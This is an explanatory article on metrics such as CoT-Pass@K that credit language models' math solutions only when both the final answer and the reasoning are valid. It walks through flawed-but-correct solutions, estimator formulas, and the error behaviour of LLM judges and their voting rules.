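# Metrics that credit a solution only when both the answer and the reasoning are valid

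## How a model reaches a right answer by wrong reasoning

In the evaluation of large language models, a joint metric credits a solution only if its final answer is right and the reasoning behind it is valid. Most published scores in mathematics check only the answer, so a model can make mistakes throughout its algebra and still get credit for reaching the correct number.

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before giving an answer. In final-answer scoring, a program ignores the chain of thought and compares only the last expression with a reference answer. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes this practice for Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science problems. The scoring software treated 1/√3 and √3/3 as the same answer, and a match earned full credit whatever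 the quality of the chain of thought.

Developers can also use the same check to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt, usually by its final answer. Training then makes the attempts that passed more likely. This process does not check the reasoning, and researchers disagree about whether it improves reasoning or only the rate of right answers. The model before this training is called the base model.

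Pass@k, a common metric, counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts ends in the right answer. When k is 1, this is ordinary accuracy. Researchers raise k to 256 or 1,024 to find out which problems a model can solve at all, but more attempts give the model more chances to reach the right answer by wrong reasoning and still get credit.

### A rhombus that comes to 480

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example, on a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest whose answers are all integers from 0 to 999. Four points A, B, C and D lie on the hyperbola x²/20 − y²/24 = 1 and form a rhombus whose diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest real number less than BD² for every such rhombus.

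Art of Problem Solving's *2024 AIME I Problems/Problem 9*, a page on a public wiki, has a valid solution. The diagonals of a rhombus are perpendicular, so if BD runs along the line y = mx, then AC runs along y = −x/m. Both lines have to meet the hyperbola, which keeps m² between 5/6 and 6/5. Putting y = mx into the equation of the hyperbola gives

(BD/2)² = 120(1 + m²)/(6 − 5m²).

This increases with m², so its lower limit is 120, at m² = 5/6. BD² is therefore always greater than 4 × 120 = 480, and the answer is 480.

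Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, also answered 480 in the attempt that Wen and colleagues reproduce. The solution starts from the correct fact that a rhombus has perpendicular diagonals that bisect each other, but wrongly concludes that ABCD must be a square, which would also require equal diagonals. It then uses a for the length of the diagonal and places P, the point where the diagonals cross, at (a/2, a/2) instead of at the origin. Requiring P to lie on the hyperbola gives a²/4 = (6/5)(a²/4) − 24, so a² = 480. The model that Wen and colleagues used to check the reasoning flagged both the claim that ABCD is a square and the position of P, but a check of only the final answer gives the solution full credit.

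Both errors are needed to reach the right answer, 480. If the rhombus is a square, then m = 1, and the formula above gives BD² = 960. But the solution mistakes a for the diagonal of the square with a corner at (a/2, a/2), when a is its side, and this halves 960 to 480.

The halving also works with numbers other than 20 and 24. For any two perpendicular lines through the origin that both meet this hyperbola, the reciprocals of the two squared half-diagonals add up to 1/20 − 1/24, or 1/120. In a square they are equal, at 1/240 each. As a rhombus approaches the bound, one diagonal grows without limit and its reciprocal shrinks to zero, so the other reciprocal approaches 1/120. The square's squared diagonal is therefore twice the bound on every hyperbola of this form that admits such rhombi. A solver who made the same two mistakes with different numbers would again get the right answer without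 having considered any rhombus but the square.

A flawed correct solution has the right final answer but reasoning that does not establish it. The most common term for this in the literature is "false positive".

### Six kinds of flaw

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted such solutions by type of flaw. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with rewards for right final answers only, then collected 680 of its solutions, four for each of 170 questions from four mathematics benchmarks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then reviewed the solutions by hand, discarded five problems, and recorded 131 flaws in solutions with right answers.

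| Kind of flaw | What happens | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The solution divides by x without checking that x is not zero, and it happens not to be | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | An unsound method lands on the right number, like cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralization | The solution tests a few cases and declares the rule general | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After invalid or disconnected steps, the right expression appears with no derivation | 21 |
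| Unverified assumptions | The solution assumes a triangle is equilateral, and the case in question happens to be | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | An error cannot reach the answer, such as a wrong sign on x when the question asks for its absolute value | 15 |

The rhombus solution combines an unverified assumption with a numerical coincidence. Mang and colleagues give an example that depends more purely on coincidence. A problem applies a three-step transformation to a point six times, gives the end position, and asks for the start. The model undid six individual steps but counted each one as a whole transformation, so it reversed only two of the six transformations. Its answer was still right because applying this transformation twice returns every point to its original position, which the solution never mentions.

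These flaws vary in severity. A teacher might take off a point for an unchecked division and give no credit for a miracle step, but the table counts both equally. The number of right answers judged flawed therefore depends on how strict the reader is. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) let their annotators disregard minor errors that do not affect the answer, so much of the last row would not count as flawed under their rule. Because strictness varies between studies, their rates can't be compared directly.

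### Memory or guesswork

In a miracle step, one of the six types of faulty reasoning, the model states a right answer that doesn't follow from its earlier work. In one example from Mang and colleagues, the problem asks for all pairs of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfy a certain equation. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then writes down the right answer, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, without deriving it. It checks this pair only at n = 1 and declares it the unique solution.

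To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues ran a direct-answer test. They made the model output a final answer with no reasoning and used beam search (a procedure that keeps the most probable continuations at each point) to extract its top 64 candidates. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flaw.

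Blind guessing cannot produce that result, because 64 different guesses spread evenly over the thousand permitted AIME answers would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. The problems were also hard for the model, which solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems in a single attempt even with its chain of thought. Mang and colleagues conclude that memorization is a significant contributor, meaning that the model saw the question and its answer during pretraining and can give the memorized answer when a derivation fails.

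Informed guessing is harder to rule out. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates include 807, 808, 809 and 810, which looks more like approximation or imprecise memory than exact recall. Mang and colleagues point out that the model did about as well on OlympiadBench, a benchmark whose answers can be formulas, intervals or functions, and that guessing should fail there. But their sample of OlympiadBench answers includes 2 and f(x) = 1/x, which are natural first guesses. The comparison between 83% and 63% is also weak evidence, because the taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps and a 20-point gap is therefore about four problems.

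Altering the problems would separate the two explanations better, because a memorized answer is useless once the numbers change. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that Minerva had solved, and found that it did no clearly better on the originals. This is evidence against memorization in Minerva's right answers generally, but it may not hold for the minority with broken derivations, or for later models. Mang and colleagues call the link between miracle steps and memorization correlational. The direct-answer test does show that the model often has a way to reach the answer without the written reasoning, and rewarding right answers reinforces that method as readily as a sound derivation.

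### How often it happens

Early estimates of how often models reach right answers by flawed reasoning were low. Lewkowycz and colleagues hand-checked one answer from a mid-sized Minerva model to each of 100 questions from MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, and estimated that 8% of right answers had incomplete or incorrect reasoning. The rate was below 5% at the easiest of the five difficulty levels and 30% at the hardest.

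They then examined problems where they expected false positives to be most common, those that the model solved at pass@256 but would have gotten wrong by majority vote over the same 256 attempts. In 270 of these problems, exactly one attempt had the right answer. They read 25 of these 270 solutions and put the share of false positives at roughly 30%, although the three categories they label as false positives add up to 40%. One solution counts the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. It takes 25³ as the first cube in the list and 250³ as the last, rounds the logarithms of those two numbers down to 4 and 7, and concludes that there are 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 cubes. The range does contain four cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the final answer of 222 is right.

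Later in 2022, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made reasoning errors among right answers a headline measure in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and had people mark every step. Their best system made at least one wrong step in 3.4% of its right answers, down from 14.0% in the best earlier work. They also trained the same model in two ways that produced nearly the same number of right answers. When it was trained to imitate human solutions, 11.4% of its right answers contained reasoning errors, compared with 19.8% when it was trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. The raters disagreed a good deal. These two figures fall to 4.8% and 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters saw it, and rise to 18.0% and 31.7% if one rater is enough.

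Wang and colleagues hand-checked solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct on three benchmarks of increasing difficulty and found that the model reached right answers by wrong reasoning more often on harder problems. Sampling more solutions and picking the best did not remove the problem, which affected pass@k more than methods that must choose one solution. The study did not test models that produce long chains of thought.

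Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) did test such models in *Brains vs. Bytes*, on problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Where a problem had a definite final answer, DeepSeek R1 found it 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini did best of the five models, with 14.3% of its solutions that reached the right answer being fully correct. The grading was strict, since a correct solution had to deal with every part of the problem without significant error, and the counts may be small (14.3% is one in seven). Even so, flawed reasoning behind right answers was far more common than Minerva's 8%.

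Mang and colleagues assembled a challenge set of 32 questions for the leading models of 2025. They chose questions that their small trained model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Human graders then marked one solution per question from each of four stronger models.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 29 | 4 | 13.8% |
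| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 29.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (thinking) | 26 | 11 | 42.3% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48.0% |

Because of that selection, the set is hard in this respect, and the rates are a poor guide to mathematics problems in general. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes could not tell whether a step was wrong or merely missing. The flaws that Mang and colleagues describe are mostly gaps in rigour. Gemini and Claude spotted a repeating pattern in a number array and asserted without proof that it continued. GPT-5 simplified an equation without considering a zero denominator. Stronger models still reach right answers through flawed reasoning, but on these questions the flaw tends to be an omission, which is harder for a reader to catch than an error such as treating a rhombus as a square.

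### Valid and faithful reasoning

Uesato and colleagues print another flawed solution that points to a separate issue. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he changes his mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. The model's text multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then says that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2, and answers 12. The annotators were right to mark this reasoning wrong because the statements are nonsense, but the arithmetic is exactly what the problem needs. The model probably multiplied by 2 for some reason other than the stated one, that a day contains two days.

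Reasoning is valid if the written steps establish the answer, and faithful if those steps produced it. Uesato and colleagues caution that a written chain of thought need not represent the model's internal process, since most of the computation happens in the network's activations.

A model's written reasoning can be valid without being faithful, that is, without reflecting how the model reached its answer. For example, a model that has memorized an answer may write a valid proof that played no part in its choice of answer. Reasoning can also be faithful but invalid, as may happen when a model tests three cases and states a general rule. Joint metrics accept the first solution and reject the second because they check only validity. Testing faithfulness requires intervening on the model, for example by withholding the chain of thought to see whether the answer stays the same.

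## Pass@k when both the answer and the reasoning must be right

The simplest joint metric is pass@k with a stricter definition of success. Pass@k comes from code generation, where a response succeeds if the program passes a set of tests. With only k responses per problem, each problem contributes a 0 or a 1, and the score can vary a lot between runs. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) got a steadier estimate by drawing more than k responses per problem (200, for k up to 100). CoT-Pass@K, the joint metric that Wen and colleagues introduced, uses the same formula but counts only responses whose answer and reasoning are both right.

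### From pass@k to CoT-Pass@K

Suppose a model writes G responses to a question, and C of them have the right answer. Now pick K of the G responses at random. There are (G choose K) ways to do this, and (G−C choose K) of them contain only wrong answers. The chance that the pick includes at least one right answer is therefore

pass@K = 1 − (G−C choose K) / (G choose K).

If fewer than K responses are wrong, every set of K responses includes a right one and the estimate is 1. A benchmark's score is the average over its questions.

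This estimate is unbiased, so it is correct on average over repeated runs. Let p be the model's true chance of answering the question correctly. The responses in any given set of K independent responses are all wrong with probability (1−p)^K. The fraction in the formula is the proportion of such sets in which every response is wrong, so its expected value is also (1−p)^K.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating p as C/G and computing pass@K as 1 − (1 − C/G)^K is biased. The result is too low because the formula assumes responses are drawn with replacement, so the same wrong response can be drawn twice. With one right answer among 8 responses and K = 8, the formula gives 0.66, even though drawing all 8 responses would always include the right one.

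For CoT-Pass@K, let D be the number of responses that have both a right answer and a valid chain of thought. D takes the place of C:

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G−D choose K) / (G choose K).

The same derivation applies, since it only requires each response to be a success or a failure. D can't be larger than C, so CoT-Pass@K can't be higher than pass@K. Verified Pass@N, which Mang and colleagues use, is the same idea with N in place of K.

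In an earlier version of their paper, Wen and colleagues required a valid chain of thought to be "logically accurate and complete". In the conference version, they require "necessary and accurate logics that lead to the ground truth" and don't mention completeness. The difference matters for stronger models, whose flaws tend to be omissions. In practice, D is whatever a language model judge approves, and the judge is instructed to look for errors, including missing steps.

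### The validity share

The same two counts give the validity share, D/C, which is the fraction of right-answer solutions whose reasoning is valid. Wen and colleagues write it P(CC|CA), the probability of a correct chain of thought given a correct answer. For a single question at K = 1, the three quantities fit together neatly:

CoT-Pass@1 = D/G = (C/G) × (D/C).

CoT-Pass@1 is accuracy times the validity share, D/C. A model's score can therefore rise after training just because it gets more answers right, even if the same proportion of those answers have flawed reasoning. D/C is also needed to tell whether the reasoning behind right answers has improved.

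Averaging the validity share over a benchmark can also mislead. The share is undefined when C is 0, so the average leaves out every question that the model never answers correctly, and the set of included questions changes as the model improves. Suppose a model solves one of two questions, with a validity share of 0.8. After training it solves both, with shares of 0.9 on the old question and 0.4 on the new one. The average falls from 0.8 to 0.65, although the model has improved on both questions. A fair comparison uses only the questions that both models solve, or reports the counts as well.

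Averaging question by question also gives a single lucky answer a lot of weight. If one question has 64 right answers, all with valid reasoning, and another has one right answer with flawed reasoning, the average share of right answers with valid reasoning is 50%. Pooling the solutions gives 64/65, or 98%. Both figures are legitimate, but they measure different things, so a paper should state which one it reports.

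### A worked example

If a question has G = 8 responses, of which C = 4 have the right answer and D = 1 also has valid reasoning, the validity share is 1/4. There are 70 ways to pick K = 4 responses. Only one of them contains only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 1 − 1/70, or 0.986. But 35 of the 70 leave out the one valid solution, so CoT-Pass@4 is 0.5.

| K | Pass@K | CoT-Pass@K | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
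| 1 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.786 | 0.250 | 0.536 |
| 4 | 0.986 | 0.500 | 0.486 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The gap grows at first and then closes, although three of the four right answers are flawed at every K. At K = G the pick contains every response, and CoT-Pass@K gives a question full credit if at least one response is valid. At that K, a model with 60 right answers, only one of which is a valid solution, scores the same as a model with 60 valid solutions.

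Over a whole benchmark, the gap at K = G is therefore the share of questions with at least one right answer but no approved solution. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo measured this gap for two generations of small and mid-sized open models in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). They drew 64 responses to each of 122 questions: the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and 32 from a Turkish olympiad. The gap at K = 64 averaged 19.7 percentage points (about 24 questions) for the older models, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and 4.1 points (about 5 questions) for the newer ones, from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families.

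At K = 1 the two generations had similar gaps, of 2.7 and 2.0 points. Yet the judge approved only 61.6% of the older models' right-answer solutions, against 94.8% for the newer ones. The older models gave so few right answers that rejecting over a third of them lowered their score only slightly at K = 1. At K = 64, many of the questions they solved had only a few right-answer solutions, all of which the judge had rejected. The newer models typically had dozens of right-answer solutions to each question they solved, and the question counted if the judge approved at least one.

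Mang and colleagues found that the gap between Pass@N and Verified Pass@N widened with N on their benchmarks. For their small model trained on final answers, Verified Pass@N on AIME 2024 appeared to level off as N approached 64, while Pass@N kept rising. Even with 1,024 attempts, Verified Pass@N reached only 26.7%.

### How a judge's mistakes add up

All of this assumes that the judge's verdicts are correct. A judge can accept invalid reasoning (a false approval) or reject valid reasoning (a false rejection). At K = 1, these errors shift the score in proportion to how often they happen, but at large K the two kinds of error have very different effects.

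Suppose a model writes 1,024 responses to a question, of which 20 reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and none through valid reasoning. The true CoT-Pass@K is zero for every K. Suppose also that the judge has a 5% chance of wrongly approving each of these 20 solutions, independently of the others. At K = 1, the expected score is 20 × 0.05 / 1,024, or about 0.1%, which is a negligible error. At K = 1,024, the question gets full credit if the judge wrongly approves even one of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 such solutions, the chance would be over 99%.

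To address this, Wen and colleagues run the judge three times on each solution. They point out that if the judge wrongly approves a flawed solution with probability p, it does so three times in a row with probability p³. When p is 5%, that is 0.0125% per solution, and the chance that the question with 20 flawed solutions gets credit drops from 64% to about 0.25%.

That calculation assumes that the three readings are independent, which is doubtful because the same model reads the same text each time. If it misses a flaw once, it will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, the judge misses the flaw in one of every 20 flawed solutions on all three readings and always catches it in the other 19. Its false approval rate is still 5%, but taking three votes doesn't reduce the chance of undeserved credit, which stays at 64%.

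Real votes lie between these extremes. Taşaltı and colleagues changed a number in the middle of correct solutions, and one judge, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, voted three times on each altered version. It approved about 93% of them on each vote. If the votes had been independent, it would have approved about 81% all three times, but it did so for 90%.

Mistakes can also be correlated across solutions, which lowers the chance of undeserved credit. If all 20 solutions make the same error, such as treating a rhombus as a square, the judge may catch it in all of them or in none. The chance of undeserved credit is then close to 5% again, however large K is, rather than the 64% that independence implies.

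False rejections, by contrast, matter less as K grows, if the samples include several valid solutions. If the judge independently rejects 20% of valid solutions, a question with one valid solution loses credit 20% of the time. With two valid solutions, the risk falls to 4%, and with 20 it is negligible. False rejections remain a serious problem when a model produces only one valid solution in a thousand attempts, because credit then depends on a single verdict. Requiring unanimous votes makes this worse. A judge that approves a valid solution 90% of the time on each independent reading approves it three times in a row only 73% of the time.

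CoT-Pass@K at large K therefore tends to be too high when the judge is lenient, which most benefits models that often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning and rarely through valid reasoning. Wen and colleagues checked some verdicts by hand, choosing cases where pass@K was slightly above zero and CoT-Pass@K was zero. This is a sensible way to find questions where the judge wrongly rejected valid reasoning, but it misses questions credited because of a false approval, since their CoT-Pass@K is above zero.

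### Requiring the right answer more than once

Another response to lucky answers is to leave the reasoning alone and ask for consistency. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed G-Pass@k, in which the G stands for "generalized" and has nothing to do with the number of responses. It is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k responses have the right answer. With G responses of which C are right, the chance of getting exactly j right answers in a pick of K is

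(C choose j) × (G−C choose K−j) / (G choose K),

and G-Pass@K adds this up for every j from τK (rounded up) to K. As τ approaches zero the requirement shrinks to one right answer, which is pass@K. At τ = 1 all K have to be right. The worked example, with four right answers among eight responses, gives these values for K = 4:

| Right answers required | τ | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | near 0 (pass@4) | 0.986 |
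| At least 2 | 0.5 | 0.757 |
| At least 3 | 0.75 | 0.243 |
| All 4 | 1 | 0.014 |

A summary version, mG-Pass@k, averages the scores for thresholds above one half. Here it is the mean of the last two rows, 0.129.

Liu and colleagues drew 48 responses per question and found large drops in scores when 16 responses all had to be right. On LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems they compiled, DeepSeek R1 scored 81.1% with a single response generated by always taking the most probable next token. The probability that 16 sampled responses would all be right was 69.5%. On 45 problems in their AIME 2024 set, OpenAI's o1-mini fell from an average accuracy of 60.3% to 15.6% under the same requirement. These are early reasoning models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but they show how much inconsistency pass@k can miss.

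A consistency requirement filters out rare lucky guesses, since a guess that succeeds one time in ten has practically no chance of succeeding 16 times in a row. But it doesn't catch a mistake that gives the right answer every time. A model that treats the rhombus as a square on every attempt always gets 480, and so does a model that has memorized 480, whatever it writes beforehand. Taşaltı and colleagues make the same point about two other alternatives to pass@k, neither of which checks the chain of thought. One uses a different reliability threshold, and the other estimates the success rate with Bayesian statistics.

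Replacing C with D in the formula for G-Pass@k would combine the two ideas. In the worked example, the score for τ = 1 would be zero because there is only one valid solution. The effect of judge errors would reverse. A single false rejection would make a set of 16 valid solutions fail, and a judge with an independent 5% false rejection rate would fail 56% of such sets.

### One name for two metrics

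A score labelled CoT-Pass may no longer require valid reasoning. When Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) discuss earlier work in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, they correctly describe CoT-Pass@K as requiring both a right answer and a valid chain of thought. But in their own results, "CoT-Pass@1" is the share of questions with the right final answer, and they report the validity of the reasoning separately.

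The distinction changes which of Palandye and colleagues' models looks best. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on grade-school word problems with several kinds of reward. The version rewarded only for steps that matched a reference solution had the highest "CoT-Pass@1", 0.64, but only 22% of its chains of thought were valid. A version with a 90% weight on steps and 10% on the final answer had a "CoT-Pass@1" of 0.61, and 60% of its chains of thought were valid. Validity was measured on only 45 questions, chosen to over-represent harder problems, whereas the 0.64 comes from the full test of 1,319 questions. A true CoT-Pass@1 can't exceed the share of valid chains of thought on the same questions, so the first model could not have scored more than 0.22 on those 45.

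### When the count of right answers is wrong

Every formula above starts from C, which can be wrong before a judge reads anything. For example, a response that hits its length limit before stating an answer counts as incorrect. When Taşaltı and colleagues raised that limit for two Qwen3.5 models on the English AIME, pass@64 rose from 40.0% to 96.7%, and the gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 stayed at exactly zero. A low score on either metric may only mean that the length limit was too low.

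The answer key can also be at fault. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to review six physics benchmarks and find the cause of apparent errors. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 cases to a wrong reference answer or an ambiguous question, 95 to the grader, and 19 to the model. These proportions don't describe physics benchmarks in general, because on four of the six the physicists reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and such questions are more likely to be defective.

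Still, the effect on scores was large. GPT-5.6-Sol's average accuracy on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written problems, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, partly because 86 of the 202 questions were dropped as defective. Its pass@4 rose from 55.9% to 91.4%, so extra attempts had done little to make up for bad questions.

Some of the grader errors were very simple. For the tension in a rope around three balls, the model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grading program compared the form of the expressions and scored the answer zero. This kind of error is unlikely on the AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but an integer key can still be wrong.

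A wrong answer key is especially harmful to a joint metric. A valid solution reaches the true answer, which doesn't match the key, so the solution is never sent to the judge. A response that does match the key has the wrong answer, so its reasoning cannot be valid, and a good judge will reject it. With enough attempts, such a question is likely to end up with C above zero and D equal to zero. It then looks the same in the gap between pass@K and CoT-Pass@K as a question that the model answered by guessing.

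## How a language model is used to judge a whole solution

CoT-Pass@K depends on how many solutions with correct answers also have valid reasoning. Each question can have up to 1,024 responses, which is too many to check by hand, so Wen and colleagues use a second language model as the judge. They chose DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, to check solutions from 32-billion-parameter models.

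### What the judge reads and returns

The judge receives the problem and the full solution, but no reference answer or reference solution, and nothing in the prompt indicates that the final answer is right. It is instructed to go through the solution step by step and list every issue under one of five headings. The examples here are flaws the judge found in solutions where the base model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached the right answer.

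| Heading | Example |
|---|---|
| Calculation error | Expanding (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b) as 2 + 4a + 4b + 8ab |
| Logical error | Ruling out colourings of an octagon because two blue vertices are adjacent, which doesn't settle the question |
| Conceptual error | Treating a rhombus as a square |
| Omission or incompleteness | Testing one point and declaring it the maximum |
| Other | Anything that fits none of the above |

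The judge then answers yes or no to whether the solution is "logically sound and free of errors in reasoning". The metric uses only this verdict from the judge. The headings are not weighted, so the judge should answer no for a harmless slip as well as for a missing proof.

The judge can also choose a poor category for an error and still reach the right verdict. One problem asks for the sum of 1/(r·r̄) over the five conjugate pairs of roots of x¹⁰ + (13x − 1)¹⁰ = 0. The base model found one pair, computed its term as 170, assumed that the other four terms were the same, and answered 850. The terms are actually 170 − 26c, with a different c for each pair, and 850 is right only because the five values of c add up to zero. The judge noticed that eight roots were missing but called this a calculation error, although the model's arithmetic was correct.

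### Three verdicts and three voting rules

Wen and colleagues combine the judge's three verdicts on each solution in three ways. The any-correct rule accepts a solution if at least one verdict is yes, the majority-correct rule if at least two are, and the all-correct rule only if all three are. Their graphs show a band between the results under the strictest and most lenient rules.

The claim that voting cuts errors exponentially applies to false approvals under the all-correct rule and to false rejections under the any-correct rule. Each rule also increases errors of the opposite kind, as the table shows for a judge whose individual verdicts are wrong 10% of the time.

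| Rule | False rejections, equal risk | False approvals, equal risk | False approvals, unequal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-correct | 0.1% | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Majority-correct | 2.8% | 2.8% | 9.8% |
| All-correct | 27.1% | 0.1% | 7.5% |

The exponential claim holds only if the verdicts are independent, as in the two "equal risk" columns. In the last column, some flaws are harder to see than others. The judge misses the flaw 91% of the time in one flawed solution out of ten, and 1% of the time in the other nine. A single verdict is still wrong 10% of the time on average, but requiring three approvals lowers false approvals only to 7.5%.

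Majority voting increases errors when a single verdict is more likely to be wrong than right. If the judge spots a certain flaw in only 30% of its readings, the majority rule approves the solution 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a single verdict and 34% for the all-correct rule. This fits a result in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025), where majority voting barely improved the checking of olympiad proofs, while rejecting a proof if any reading found an error brought steady gains. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that majority voting over repeated verdicts did not help on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, but did on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Those judges had the different task of deciding whether answers were right, but the contrast suggests that the benefit of voting has to be measured for each benchmark.

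The rules also differ in how they treat a reading that ends without a verdict. In Taşaltı and colleagues' tests, the any-correct and all-correct rules counted it as a rejection, while the majority rule left it out. This matters a great deal for the 8B judge, which returned no verdict in 16.5% of its readings in those tests. On 720 unaltered right-answer solutions, it approved 96.9% under the any-correct rule, 90.1% under the majority rule and 36.4% under the all-correct rule. It was also inconsistent, giving both yes and no verdicts to 22% of the solutions that received three verdicts, compared with 2% and 7% for two larger judges. Nobody had checked by hand that all 720 solutions were valid, so the approval rates don't measure accuracy.

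A judge can also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. Google's Gemma-4-26B did so in 33% to 54% of its readings of Qwen3.5 solutions to competition problems. For models in thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering, the average gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64 was 5.7 percentage points with Gemma as the judge and 1.4 points with Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B judging the same solutions. Counting Gemma's unfinished readings as approvals would remove 93% of its gap, so most of that gap may be due to the judge's token limit rather than flawed reasoning. Raising the limit would require more compute, and judging one solution three times already took 10,000 to 24,000 tokens.

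### Manual inspection and agreement between judges

Wen and colleagues hand-checked questions where CoT-Pass@K was zero, and they present ten cases from those checks. In each, the judge rejected a solution by the base model, and they agree that the reasoning is flawed.

These ten cases can't be used to estimate an error rate because they are not a random sample. The comparison between the base model and the trained model also depends on the judge being right when it approves the trained model's solutions, and none of the cases tests that.

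Problem 5 of the 2024 AIME I shows why approved solutions need checking. In a later run with a larger judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the trained model gave the right answer in 483 of 1,024 responses, and the judge approved only one of them. The problem therefore counts as solved at K = 1,024, but the credit is undeserved if that approval was a mistake. If the approval was correct, it would be worth checking whether any of the 482 rejected solutions used the same argument. Checking a random sample of approved solutions would be more informative than checking this one. If people read 100 of them and found no flaws, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of approved solutions were flawed.

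Wen and colleagues also repeated their evaluation with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Both were somewhat stricter than the 8B judge but produced the same pattern of results, and their verdicts typically correlated at around 0.7 with those of the 8B judge. The conclusion therefore doesn't depend on one judge's quirks, though it could still depend on a mistake that all three share. Taşaltı and colleagues raise this objection, and their tests with planted errors suggest that judges often rely on the final answer.

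Shared mistakes are common in other judging tasks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

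9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly estimates that ten models choosing the better of two responses provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Neither result comes from checking mathematical reasoning, so the numbers may differ for that task, but agreement among three judges should not count as three independent confirmations.

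### Gemini 2.5 Pro against expert labels

Mang and colleagues tested their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, more thoroughly by comparing it with human experts on both approved and rejected solutions. Their prompt includes the reference answer and describes the six kinds of flaw in their taxonomy, with typical symptoms and reasons why the answer might still be right. They also instruct the judge to ignore mistakes corrected later in the solution. The 859 solutions with right answers came from two versions of a small model, one trained on final answers and the other with rubric rewards.

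| | Gemini: valid | Gemini: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: valid | 462 | 93 |
| Experts: flawed | 9 | 295 |

Mang and colleagues summarize this as an F1 score of 0.90. F1 combines two measures of how well a judge finds a chosen class of solutions. Precision is the fraction of solutions the judge puts in that class that really belong there, and recall is the fraction of the class that the judge finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

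F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Here the positive class is valid solutions. Precision is 462/471 (98.1%), recall is 462/555 (83.2%), and F1 is 0.90. If flawed solutions were the positive class, the same verdicts would give a precision of 295/388 (76.0%), a recall of 295/304 (97.0%), and an F1 of 0.85.

The score also depends on how common the chosen class is. In this sample, a judge that approved every solution would get an F1 of 0.79 for finding valid solutions, while one that rejected every solution would get 0.52 for finding flawed ones. The 0.85 for finding flawed solutions is therefore more impressive than the 0.90 for finding valid ones.

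The four counts are more useful than either score. Gemini approved only 3% of the flawed solutions but rejected 17% of the valid ones. The experts considered 93 of the 388 solutions it rejected (nearly a quarter) to be valid, although Mang and colleagues write that it makes very few spurious accusations. Gemini's strictness lowers the measured validity share (the fraction of right-answer solutions with valid reasoning) from 65% to 55%.

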